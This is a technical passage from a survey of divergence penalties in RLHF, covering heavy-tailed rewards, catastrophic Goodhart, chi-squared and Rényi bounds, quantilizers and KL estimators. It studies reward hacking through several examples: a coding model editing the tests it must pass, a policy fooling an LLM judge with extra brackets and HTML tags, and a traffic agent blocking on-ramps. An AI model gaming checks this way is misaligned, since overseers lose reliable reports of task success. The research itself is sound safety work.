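With many possible answers, the upper tail of the proxy reward matters, that is, how often the reference policy gives answers with extremely high scores. The best attainable score is V = min over λ of {λ + β E[f*((r − λ)/β)]}, so it is finite only if the average of f* is finite. For the α-family,

f*(s) = ([1 + (α − 1)s]^(α/(α−1)) − 1) / α,

where a negative bracket counts as zero if α is above 1, and the formula has limits at α = 0 and α = 1. The faster f* grows, the thinner the tail must be.

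| Divergence | f*(s) for large s | V is finite if, under π0, the proxy reward has |
|---|---|---|
| α below 1, including forward KL and Hellinger | infinite from s = 1/(1 − α) | an upper limit |
| reverse KL | grows like e^s | a finite average of e^(r/β) |
| α above 1 | grows like s^(α/(α−1)) | a finite moment of order α/(α − 1) |
| chi-squared | grows like s² | a finite variance |

(A moment of order k is the average of the k-th power, here of the positive rewards.)

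When rewards are normally distributed, V is infinite under forward KL because the rewards have no upper limit, but it is finite under reverse KL and chi-squared. If the chance of a reward above x falls like e^(−x), V is finite under reverse KL only when β is above 1. If it falls like 1/x³, V is infinite under reverse KL for any β, but still finite under chi-squared for any β.

A real language model's answers are limited in length, so there are finitely many of them and V is always finite. In practice, the infinities in the theory correspond to a few enormous scores dominating the objective, which can happen even if the reference model almost never gives the answers that receive them.

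### Catastrophic Goodhart

A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if, for every positive a, the chance of exceeding x eventually falls more slowly than e^(−ax). Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under π0, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and, at the same time, an arbitrarily small reverse KL divergence from π0.

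For example, suppose the proxy reward contains an error that exceeds x with probability 1/x³, for any x above 1. A policy raises the probability of errors above some threshold T to 10/T and otherwise behaves like the reference policy.

| T | Probability of an error above T | Rise in average proxy reward | Reverse KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 14.8 | 1.06 | 5,000 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 15.0 | 0.15 | 50,000 |
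| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 15.0 | 0.0003 | 50 million |

In the last row, the policy matches the reference policy in all but one answer in 100,000, yet its average proxy reward is 15 higher. Even rarer and larger errors can raise the average further.

Raising the probability of rewards above T to c/T adds at least about c to the average reward, because each of those rewards exceeds T. The reverse KL divergence is at most about (c/T) × ln(1/p), where p is the original probability of exceeding T. With a heavy tail, ln(1/p) grows more slowly than T, so the divergence shrinks to zero as T increases. With an exponential tail, ln(1/p) grows in proportion to T, and the divergence does not vanish.

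If the true reward is light-tailed, a policy very close to π0 in reverse KL can't have a much higher average true reward than π0. So these policies have an enormous proxy reward but gain almost no true reward, which Kwa and colleagues call *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it. The theorem shows that such policies exist and score well on the objective, but not that training finds them.

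Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error and the true reward are independent and both light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, the optimal policy's true reward grows without limit as β falls to zero. When the exponential averages are finite, this happens because the reverse KL optimum multiplies each answer's probability by e^(r/β), which splits into one factor for the true reward and another for the error. Since the error is independent of the true reward, its factor has no effect on the distribution of true rewards.

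But independence is a strong assumption. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true rewards follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The error is zero for answers whose true reward is below −1 or above 1, and has a standard deviation of 2 for those in between. The proxy is right on average at every level of true reward. But as the proxy reward required to keep an answer rises, nearly all the answers kept are mediocre ones with large errors, and their average true reward tends to zero.

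Some training programs adjust β automatically to hold the KL divergence near a target. Kwa and colleagues argue informally that this could worsen reward hacking under heavy tails. A policy can then raise its proxy reward by making its rare errors more extreme, and it can offset the added divergence by giving up real quality.

### Do reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each of two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling 7B-alpha, with 7 billion. They also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat, a more realistic reference model. The scores looked roughly normal, except that Starling's scores for random tokens could have had either a light or a heavy tail.

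Random samples rarely include extreme rewards, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling would overrate. The best sequence scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for Llama's own text. Llama's probability of writing that sequence was about e^(−1340). A policy that wrote it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 and gain about 0.02 in reward. With the same divergence, a policy could instead always give an answer from the best 1 in 630,000 of Llama's answers.

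These measurements make catastrophic Goodhart unlikely for the two models, although a better search might find higher scores. Developers still observe reward hacking with ordinary reward models. Kwa and colleagues suspect this happens because the errors depend on the true reward, so that the answers a reward model overrates most tend to be bad ones. The three-answer example has this kind of error but no heavy tail.

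Heavy tails seem more likely when the reward comes from the outside world. Kwa and colleagues mention a stock-trading agent whose reward is its profit, since financial returns are heavy-tailed. Clipping the reward would remove the tail, but the agent would then have no reason to care about very large gains and losses. If rare, enormous rewards drove training, developers could probably find them by sorting the training logs by reward, which would be much easier than finding them by sampling answers from the finished model.

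### Why chi-squared limits the damage

Let e(y) be the error in an answer's reward, ē its average under π0, and t(y) the density ratio. The amount by which fine-tuning raises the average error is

Σ π0(y) (t(y) − 1) (e(y) − ē).

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a sum of products like this is at most the product of the two root-mean-squares. The first, √(Σ π0 (t − 1)²), equals √(2D), where D is the chi-squared divergence. The second is the standard deviation of the error under π0. Therefore

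**rise in average error ≤ √(2D) × standard deviation of the error.**

With a chi-squared limit of D = 0.5, fine-tuning can raise the average error by at most one standard deviation, which is 0.87 in the heavy-tailed example. In that example, a reverse KL limit of any size allows an unlimited rise. With a chi-squared penalty instead of a limit, errors can add at most their variance divided by 2β to the penalized score.

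### A guarantee from correlation

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses this inequality to derive a guarantee about the true reward. The paper defines a reasonable proxy as one that has a positive correlation ρ with the true reward across the situations and actions that the reference policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on such a proxy has a lower true reward than the reference policy.

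One of their examples is a simulator in which a few autonomous cars regulate motorway traffic. The true reward is higher when total commuting time is shorter, and the proxy is average speed. In normal driving, total commuting time falls as average speed rises. But a policy trained on the proxy learns to block the on-ramps, so the cars on the motorway go faster while those on the ramps wait indefinitely.

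Let σ be the standard deviation of each reward under the reference policy. For every policy,

**(true gain)/σ_true ≥ (1/ρ) × [(proxy gain)/σ_proxy − √((1 − ρ²) × 2D)].**

The proof splits the standardized proxy into a part proportional to the true reward and a remainder with variance 1 − ρ². The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits how much a policy can exploit the remainder. The bracket suggests maximizing the proxy reward minus σ_proxy √(1 − ρ²) × √(2D). This penalty is weaker when the proxy is more accurate, and it is proportional to the square root of the divergence, unlike the penalties in the objectives considered so far.

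In the three-answer example, if the rare answer has a true reward of −3, ρ is slightly negative, so the guarantee doesn't apply even though the proxy is wrong on only 1% of answers. If the rare answer's true reward is −1 instead, ρ is 0.43 and the guarantee applies. The best policy under this objective then gives the rare answer 5.1% of the time and never gives the bad one. The formula guarantees a true reward of at least −0.07, and the policy's actual true reward is −0.05, compared with −0.10 for the reference policy.

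A chi-squared penalty does not prevent reward hacking if it is too weak. In the same case, a chi-squared policy with a proxy reward of 0.502 has a true reward of −0.17, which is reward hacking by this definition. A reverse KL policy with the same proxy reward has a true reward of −0.21. Setting the right strength requires an estimate of ρ, perhaps from a small set of carefully rated answers.

The guarantee can also be uninformative. For every ρ between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases where some policy improves both rewards but the right-hand side is never positive. In their examples, much of the proxy's error lies in situations that the agent's actions cannot change, but that error still enters the formula. Maximizing the right-hand side then prevents reward hacking only by keeping the reference policy.

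### Actions or situations

Small changes in an agent's actions can add up to a large change in outcome over many steps. Laidlaw and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated insulin pump whose proxy reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step takes actions close to the reference policy's, but the patient's blood sugar ends up far outside the healthy range. They prove that no f-divergence penalty computed only from action probabilities and averaged over time can guarantee that a higher penalized score means a higher true reward.

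The method therefore penalizes the divergence between the two policies' *occupancy measures*, which record how often a policy visits each situation and takes each action there. A second network estimates the density ratio by learning to tell the two policies' behavior apart. The next table gives the median true reward over five runs, at the best penalty strength for each method. "Visits" marks penalties that compare situations and actions together.

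| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL, actions | Chi-squared, actions | KL, visits | Chi-squared, visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
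| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | same as actions | same as actions |

In the pandemic simulation, the policy sets the level of lockdown, and the proxy leaves out the political downsides of some decisions. In the tomato-watering grid world, a robot can earn proxy reward by standing in a sprinkler that makes every tomato look watered. For RLHF, a small reward model provides the proxy reward, and a larger one is used in place of the true reward.

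Every penalty prevented the collapse that occurred without one. Whether the penalty compared actions or visits usually mattered more than which divergence it used. For insulin, neither penalty on actions improved on the reference policy, but both penalties on visits did. Chi-squared beat KL by a wide margin only in the grid world. In the pandemic simulation, KL did slightly better than chi-squared when Laidlaw and colleagues compared situations without actions.

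The difference was small in the RLHF row, which is the most relevant to chatbots. Chi-squared led by 0.13, while the standard deviation across the KL runs was 0.27. The comparison also used the true reward to choose each method's penalty strength, which favors every method equally but is something a developer could not do. Chi-squared and visit-based penalties tended to work over a wider range of strengths, which would make them easier to use.

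For a chatbot that writes a single reply, penalties on actions and on visits are equivalent. Laidlaw and colleagues expected the two penalties to differ once developers trained models to hold long conversations and use tools.

### Chi-squared preference optimization

Reward errors also arise because a fixed set of human comparisons omits some answers. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that reverse KL is too weak in this setting, and they change one line of direct preference optimization (DPO) to fix the problem.

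DPO needs no separate reward model because, under a reverse KL penalty, an answer's reward equals β ln t plus a constant, where t is the density ratio between the fine-tuned policy and the reference policy. Huang and colleagues' method, χPO, replaces ln t with t + ln t, which corresponds to penalizing the sum of chi-squared and reverse KL. The chi-squared term controls large density ratios, and the KL term keeps every probability above zero, which the substitution requires. If rewards range from 0 to R, no density ratio can exceed roughly 1 + R/β, whereas under reverse KL alone it can reach roughly e^(R/β).

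The paper's main example has a safe answer with a true reward of ½, which the reference policy gives half the time. It also has two rare answers, one with a true reward of 1 and one with 0, and the remaining answers are all worth 0. Suppose there are 1,000 comparisons and each rare answer has a probability of one in 2,000. There is then a 14% chance that neither appears in the data. In that case, the comparisons can't show which of the two is good, and the fitted reward may favor the wrong one.

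If that happens and β is 0.072, DPO gives the worthless rare answer half of the time. χPO gives it 0.4% of the time and the safe answer 99%. The difference is partly because χPO's penalty is stronger at the same β. With the best β for each method, DPO gives the safe answer 94% of the time and χPO more than 99%. Huang and colleagues use a more elaborate example to show that DPO can fail at every β.

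The general theorem for χPO bounds its shortfall in true reward, relative to any other policy, by a constant times √(C/n), where n is the number of comparisons and C is the other policy's average density ratio, which equals 1 + 2D. With enough data, χPO therefore does about as well as any policy whose answers the data cover reasonably well. The corresponding guarantee for DPO depends on the worst-covered policy that the model can represent, even if that policy is undesirable.

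The guarantee weakens as the range of rewards grows, because its constant increases exponentially with that range. Huang and colleagues trace this to the standard model of human comparisons, in which a large difference in reward makes people's choices nearly certain, so those choices give little information about how large the difference is. The best β also depends on quantities that a developer does not know.

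### Rényi limits

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, extend the argument to Rényi divergences. For α above 1, these are

ln(Σ π0(y) t(y)^α) / (α − 1),

an increasing function of the α-divergence. A limit on one is therefore a limit on the other, and the best policy within it has the same form as under an α-divergence penalty.

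If a reward's chance of exceeding x falls at least as fast as e^(−x^θ), up to scale, then any fixed limit on the Rényi divergence keeps the rise in the proxy reward to at most a constant times (limit + another constant)^(1/θ). The tail is like a normal distribution's at θ = 2 and heavy for θ below 1. The bound rules out the unlimited proxy reward of catastrophic Goodhart, but a policy can still exploit errors in the proxy without exceeding the bound.

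The theorem does not carry over to a Rényi *penalty*. A policy that gives only answers with rewards above x, in the same proportions as π0, has a Rényi divergence of ln(1/p) for every α, where p is the probability of those answers under π0. With a heavy tail, ln(1/p) grows more slowly than x, so the reward eventually outgrows the penalty for any β. The logarithm in the Rényi formula causes this problem, which an ordinary chi-squared penalty does not have.

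Zhang and colleagues nonetheless used a penalty in their experiments, with β = 1. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on the scores of a small reward model and evaluated the results with a stronger reward model. To create heavy tails, they raised the absolute value of each training score to the power 6, 8 or 10 and kept its sign. The scores from the stronger reward model rose and then fell during training under reverse KL, but rose and levelled off under Rényi penalties with α from 2 to 10.

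The same pattern appeared without artificial scores, in an attack that trained a model to find token sequences that fool a reward model. Under reverse KL, the target reward kept rising while a separate reward model's score eventually fell. With α = 2 and α = 4, the two scores tended to rise together and then flatten.

The results suggest that a Rényi penalty can prevent over-optimization, but they don't show whether this is due to the penalty's shape or its strength. For small changes to the policy, a Rényi penalty is α times as strong as a reverse KL penalty with the same β, so at α = 10 it starts out ten times as strong. A reverse KL penalty with a larger β might also have stopped the policy before the decline.

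### Quantilizers

The strictest member of this group limits the density ratio itself. A *quantilizer*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, ranks the reference policy's answers by proxy reward and samples from the top fraction q in their original proportions, so no answer becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the reference policy. In the section on utility functions, the same cap leads to the average of the best outcomes.

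With q = 10%, the quantilizer gives the fabrication 10% of the time, whether the fabrication's proxy reward is 3 or 3 million, because only the ranking matters. The average true reward is −0.30. If harm is never negative, the expected harm is guaranteed to be at most ten times that of the reference policy π0. This bound requires only that the average harm under π0 is finite, which is the limit of the moment condition as α goes to infinity.

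*Best-of-N* sampling, which draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, has a similar cap, since no answer can become more than N times as likely. Best-of-10 returns the fabrication 9.6% of the time, and best-of-100 returns it 63% of the time. In *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) study a softer version that chooses randomly among the N answers, favoring those with higher scores. They find that it reduces over-optimization, especially when the proxy is poor.

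### Penalties against over-optimization in practice

Gao, Schulman and Hilton established the usual test for reward hacking in their 2022 paper *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a small reward model to supply the training reward and a larger one to stand in for the true reward. As training moved the policy away from the reference model, the larger model's score eventually fell while the smaller one's kept rising.

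More recent work supports using a KL penalty but is divided on whether it is the best tool. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) describes the usual per-token penalty as a significant protection that restricts the policy too much, and proposes a penalty on the reward model's internal representation of the answers instead.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares four ways of training Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Training without any penalty usually improved only modestly on the starting model. A KL penalty worked fairly well, and periodically resetting the reference model to the current model sometimes worked better. A penalty on the size of the training gradient, with no KL term, did best in most cases. With the strongest reward model, where there was less hacking to prevent,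 resetting the reference model did best by a small margin.

So the choice among divergences may matter less than other choices in training, at least for reward models without heavy tails.

### What a stricter penalty gives up

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality applies to the true reward as well as the error, so a chi-squared limit of 0.5 also prevents the average true reward from rising by more than one standard deviation. The limit restricts rare discoveries the most. A proof that the reference model would find once in a million attempts can reach a probability of only 0.1%. A method that lowers the reward where several reward models disagree could leave the reward for such a proof unchanged, provided that the models agree about it.

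These guarantees are relative to the reference policy. If the reference policy gives dangerous advice 1% of the time, a tenfold cap allows the fine-tuned policy to give it 10% of the time. Laidlaw and colleagues show that a near-optimal reference policy leads to a near-optimal result, provided that the right-hand side of their formula isn't negative. A weak reference policy has no such guarantee and also leaves more good answers out of reach.

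The penalties also measure changes in probability, which may have little to do with changes in intent. Suppose a coding model has a 1% chance of cheating by editing the tests it is supposed to pass. If it always cheats but otherwise writes as before, the reverse KL divergence is ln 100, or about 4.6. A harmless change of style that adds 0.01 per token has a divergence of 10 over 1,000 tokens, so its penalty is about twice that for cheating. The chi-squared divergence is about 50 for the cheating and around 200 million for the style. This gap is wider because density ratios multiply from token to token.

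The upper tail of reward is irrelevant when a program marks each answer only as right or wrong. Suppose the reference model passes honestly 10% of the time and by cheating 1% of the time. Answers with equal rewards keep their original proportions, so once the fine-tuned model passes every time, about 9% of its answers are cheats, whichever divergence the developer chose.

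## Whether real training reaches the optimum the theory describes

The optimal policies in the previous sections exactly maximize the penalized objective with a fixed reference policy. A training run takes many small steps based on sampled answers and may stop long before it reaches an optimum. Some common shortcuts also change the penalty, so a developer who intends to use reverse KL may get the risk attitude that another divergence imposes.

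### Three estimators of one divergence

A program can't average over every possible answer, so it estimates the reverse KL divergence from answers that the model samples. John Schulman described three common formulas in a 2020 blog post. For a sampled answer with density ratio t, they are

- k1 = ln t
- k2 = ½ (ln t)²
- k3 = 1/t − 1 + ln t

The average of 1/t over the model's own answers is 1, so k1 and k3 both average to exactly the reverse KL divergence. The average of k2 is close to it only when the policy is near π0. Many developers prefer k3 because it is never negative and usually varies less from sample to sample than k1.

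The program can subtract β times the estimate from the answer's reward, or add it to the *loss*, the quantity that training lowers by following its gradient. A change in the policy alters the average penalty by changing both each answer's estimate and the chance of sampling that answer. The gradient accounts only for the change in sampling chances if the penalty is in the reward, and only for the change in estimates if it is in the loss.

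Suppose a prompt has two possible answers. The reference policy gives each answer half the time, and the model now gives the first 90% of the time, so the density ratios are 1.8 and 0.2. The table shows each penalty's average pull on the log-odds of the first answer at β = 1. A positive number means the penalty moves the model back towards the reference policy.

| Estimator | In the reward | In the loss |
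|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.198 | 0 |
| k2 | −0.101 | 0.198 |
| k3 | −0.202 | 0.400 |

The true gradient of the reverse KL is 0.198. The estimator k1 gives this gradient when it is used in the reward, and k2 gives it when used in the loss. If k1 is used in the loss instead, the reference policy drops out of the gradient, leaving only noise that averages to zero. Using k3 in the reward moves the model further from the reference, because the estimate is 2.39 for the second answer, which the model should be giving more often, and only 0.14 for the first.

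The remaining case, k3 in the loss, is the standard choice in GRPO. Its pull of 0.400 is the gradient of *forward* KL. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) proves this in general, though it swaps the names "forward" and "reverse". In its simulations, a policy trained this way approached the forward KL optimum, not the reverse KL one, as the number of samples per step grew. Tang and Munos call the regularization "completely incidental" because it comes entirely from the term 1/t − 1, which Schulman added only to reduce noise. Doubling that term would double the pull without changing the average estimate.

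For the ordinary, bad and rare answers at β = 1, this substitution would raise the rare answer's optimal probability from 17.7% to 67.9%. It also changes the risk attitude, because it replaces the exponential utility with a logarithmic one.

A real run may not reach that optimum. If the model in the two-answer case gave the second answer only 0.1% of the time, that answer would supply 99.9% of the average pull, with a coefficient of about 500 each time it was sampled, but most batches would not include it. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that the variance of this coefficient equals a chi-squared divergence, which can be very large. A language model has far more rare answers than any batch can contain, so forward KL may often fail to protect them in practice as it does in theory.

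Programs often reuse answers from a slightly earlier policy, which causes a further error. Liu and colleagues note that penalties in the loss usually lack the weights needed to correct for this. If the samples in the two-answer case came from the original 50:50 policy, k2 in the loss would pull with a strength of 0.75 instead of 0.198. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives the weighting each version of the penalty needs.

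### What the estimators did in language models

In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems. They put k1 or k3 in either the reward or the loss, and tested four penalty strengths from 0.05 to 1. The failures matched the table. With k3 in the reward, training collapsed partly or completely at every strength. With k1 in the loss, training either resembled training without a penalty or became unstable.

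The other two versions were stable, and k1 in the reward did better than k3 in the loss. At β = 0.05, its relative advantage on mathematics and university science questions was 6% and 19% for Qwen, and 16% and 4% for Llama. Shah and colleagues also found that the Qwen model trained with k3 in the loss had a lower forward KL divergence from the reference than the one trained with k1 in the reward, and that it spread its probability more evenly. One would expect both results if k3 in the loss had really penalized forward KL.

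Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with β = 0.5, using either k3 (the incorrect version) or k2 (the correct one) in the loss. The model trained with k3 had a slightly higher average score across several mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| none | 19.0 |
| no penalty | 41.4 |
| k1 in the loss | 41.8 |
| k2 in the loss (reverse KL) | 29.6 |
| k3 in the loss (forward KL) | 31.4 |

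The small gap between the last two rows is expected, because a penalty this strong keeps the model near π0, where all the divergences have nearly the same effect. Having an effective penalty at all mattered far more than the choice of divergence.

Noise in the estimate may matter as much as the direction of the KL. *EMA Policy Gradient* describes an estimator that calculates the divergence exactly for the most likely tokens at each position and samples only the rest. Replacing k3 with this estimator of forward KL raised average accuracy from 34.8% to 42.3% for a 3-billion-parameter model trained to answer questions with a search engine. Both estimators give the gradient of forward KL on average, so the gain came from the lower noise. With the matching estimator of reverse KL, accuracy was 36.4%, but adding a term that encourages variety raised it to 42.5%.

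Putting k1 in the reward is unsafe with some algorithms. When Yao and colleagues did so under GRPO, all three of their models collapsed. GRPO divides rewards by their spread within a group, whereas the algorithm Shah and colleagues used does not. If every answer in a group is correct, the rewards differ only in their penalties, so dividing by the spread cancels β, and a penalty with β = 0.001 affects the update as much as one with β = 1.

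Yao and colleagues therefore add the penalty after the division, but β still loses its usual meaning, because GRPO in effect maximizes 2 arcsin √p instead of the success rate p. Suppose the reference policy solves a problem half of the time and the reverse KL penalty has β = 1. The optimal policy under the ordinary objective solves the problem 73% of the time. Under GRPO's objective with very large groups, the optimal policy solves it every time, as it does for any β below about 1.5. On tasks with right-or-wrong rewards, GRPO can override the exponential utility that the penalty is supposed to impose.

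### Whole answers and single tokens

The theory treats an answer as a single choice, but a language model writes it token by token. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains, the reward usually arrives at the end, while the program spreads the KL penalty over the tokens. For reverse KL this makes no difference. An answer's density ratio is the product of its tokens' density ratios, so its logarithm is a sum:

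KL(π‖π0) = average over the policy's answers of Σ (reverse KL at each token).

Other divergences don't split up this way. Suppose an answer consists of 100 tokens with two options each. The reference policy picks each option half the time, and the fine-tuned policy picks the first option 90% of the time.

| Divergence | Summed over tokens | On whole answers |
|---|---|---|
| forward KL | 51 | 51 |
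| Hellinger | 42 | 4 |
| reverse KL | 37 | 37 |
| chi-squared | 32 | 1.5 × 10²¹ |

Forward KL agrees here only because the tokens are independent. On whole answers, it weights each partial text by how often the reference policy writes it, while a training program weights it by how often the current policy does. If the model has almost stopped writing some opening, a penalty summed over its own samples does little to keep its continuations of that opening close to the reference policy's.

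The choice also changes the optimal policy. Suppose each answer in the three-answer example has two tokens, and some answers share a first token. The next table gives the rare answer's optimal probability at β = 1.

| Divergence | Penalty on whole answers | Per token, rare and bad share a first token | Per token, ordinary and bad share a first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| forward KL | 67.9% | 26.3% | 67.8% |
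| Hellinger | 63.9% | 23.3% | 63.9% |
| reverse KL | 17.7% | 17.7% | 17.7% |
| chi-squared | 4.1% | 5.1% | 4.0% |

Under forward KL, the rare answer's probability falls from 68% to 26% only because it begins with the same word as a bad answer. So with a per-token penalty, only reverse KL gives a utility function over the rewards of whole answers. Under the other divergences, the attitude to risk depends on how the answers are worded.

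Many programs take another shortcut, differentiating each token's penalty separately, which affects reverse KL too. An early token influences all later penalties, so its weight in the gradient should contain the sum of ln t from that token to the end of the answer. With the shortcut, the weight contains only that token's own ln t. In the example where the rare and bad answers share a first token, training with reverse KL would then settle at 48% for the rare answer instead of 17.7%. This is because the shared first token's value would be 2.43, the average reward that follows it, whereas including the later penalty would reduce that value to 0.85.

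This shortcut changes the risk attitude, but experiments give mixed results on whether it hurts performance. Yao and colleagues restored the missing terms and compared the result with the usual penalty in the loss. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, pass@16 rose by about 11 points for a 30-billion-parameter model and by 1 point for a 1.7-billion-parameter one, but fell by 2 points for a 4-billion-parameter one. *EMA Policy Gradient* recommends leaving those terms out for long reasoning, arguing that penalizing a token for everything after it does not help when answers are long and rewards are reliable. Its evidence is that WARP, a method with a whole-answer penalty, averaged 10.6% on the search task, against 31.2% for GRPO. WARP also differs from GRPO in other ways, so the penalty may not explain the whole gap. Benchmark scores also can't show which policy is closer to the theoretical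 optimum, since that optimum need not have the highest score.

### References that move

Some developers periodically replace the reference policy with the current model. Under reverse KL, each round that reaches its optimum multiplies an answer's probability by e^(r/β), up to a constant, so after i rounds the policy is proportional to π0(y) e^(ir/β). *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that this is the optimum for a single round with penalty strength β/i. The Arrow–Pratt coefficient relative to the original model is then −i/β. Its magnitude grows with every reset, so the risk attitude depends on the number of rounds as well as on β.

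Resets also make the choice of divergence less important. Close to the reference, every α-divergence gives t ≈ 1 + (r − r̄)/β, and multiplying many such factors close to 1 gives an exponential. Ten rounds at β = 10 give the rare answer about 26% under forward KL, 18% under reverse KL and 13% under chi-squared, a much narrower range than after a single round at β = 1. As the rounds become smaller and more numerous, all three converge on the reverse KL result.

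An averaged reference moves continuously. *EMA Policy Gradient* uses an exponential moving average (EMA) of the model's parameters, in which each update keeps a fraction η of the old average and adds 1 − η of the current model. Suppose the reward pushes the parameters steadily in one direction, and the penalty removes a fraction m of the gap between the model and the average at each step. The paper's equations for this gap imply that the model keeps moving at

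(1 − η) / (1 − η + m)

of its unpenalized speed. With η = 0.99 and m = 0.01, that is half speed. With a fixed reference, η is 1 and the model eventually stops. An averaged reference therefore limits how fast the model moves away from where it started, but sets no limit on how far it goes.

If training reached the exact optimum, resetting the reference would be no better than choosing a smaller β. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* tested this on summaries of Reddit posts, with a larger reward model as the judge. Resets raised a 1-billion-parameter model's win rate against the reference summaries from 62% to 78%, and no fixed penalty strength matched them. Two other models also gained a lot from resets, and a fourth gained nothing. The paper attributes the gains to long training between resets, which it says leads to parameter settings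 where small changes barely affect the reward and where the reward model is more accurate. Whatever the reason, two procedures with the same theoretical optimum produced models of very different quality, which weakens any prediction based on the optimum alone.

### Training with little or no penalty

Developers disagree on whether to keep the penalty when a program checks the answers. According to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the teams behind the open models GLM-4.5 and Olmo dropped it in 2025 so that their models could move further, while the Kimi team kept it for stability. *EMA Policy Gradient* reports that a small positive β was needed to prevent collapse when training all of a model's parameters. Shah and colleagues found that β = 0.005 stabilized some runs trained on samples from much older versions of the model, but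 training without a penalty did best in a code experiment with fresh samples. These are mostly small experiments and reports from 2025, so they are weak evidence about the largest training runs of late 2026.

The effect of a KL penalty seems to depend a good deal on how reliable the reward is. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model that started at 37.5% accuracy on school mathematics. With a rule-based reward, accuracy reached 72.9% without a penalty and 72.4% with one. When another small language model judged the answers, accuracy fell to 1.9% without a penalty and rose to 55.5% with one. In a similar run, a smaller model trained without a penalty learned to fool the judge by adding extra brackets and new HTML tags.

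At β = 0, the divergence penalty disappears and the optimal policy always gives the answer with the highest reward. The best attainable score is that reward, however rarely the reference model gets it, which amounts to valuing the reference model's rewards with extreme risk seeking. A very small β has nearly the same effect. With β = 0.001 and rewards of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the optimal policy under reverse KL has e^1000 times the reference model's odds of answering correctly, so in practice something other than the penalty must stop the policy before it reaches that optimum.

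One candidate is clipping, a feature of PPO (proximal policy optimization) and GRPO that *From Approximation to Emergence* describes as "meant to limit update size". The program compares the current policy with the one that produced the latest batch of answers. Once a good answer is, say, 20% likelier than it was under that earlier policy, making it likelier still does not increase the training objective for that batch. The next batch starts from the new policy, so an answer that starts at 1% could reach 95% in 25 batches. Clipping is therefore another limit on how fast the policy changes, and it has no effect if the program makes only one update per batch.

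Early stopping limits the total distance the policy moves, and the resulting risk attitude depends on how each step works. If each step solved a small KL-penalized problem around the current policy with penalty strength β, stopping after i steps would give the exponential formula with strength β/i, as with repeated resets, so the developer would choose an exponential utility by choosing when to stop.

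Plain gradient ascent on the expected reward instead favors answers that are already common (see the section on diversity). Suppose that each answer has its own adjustable score. At the start of training in the three-answer example, the ordinary answer's score rises at a rate of 0.054, the rare answer's rises at 0.031, and the bad answer's falls at 0.085. The ordinary answer's score rises faster than the rare answer's, even though their rewards are 0 and 3, because the ordinary answer is 90 times as common. If training stopped at that point, no increasing utility function over rewards could describe the result. A language model shares its parameters among all its answers, so neither formula describes it exactly.

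Removing the penalty removes the risk attitude that the divergence imposed, but the training algorithm may still impose another. GRPO, for example, gives more weight to very easy and very hard problems.
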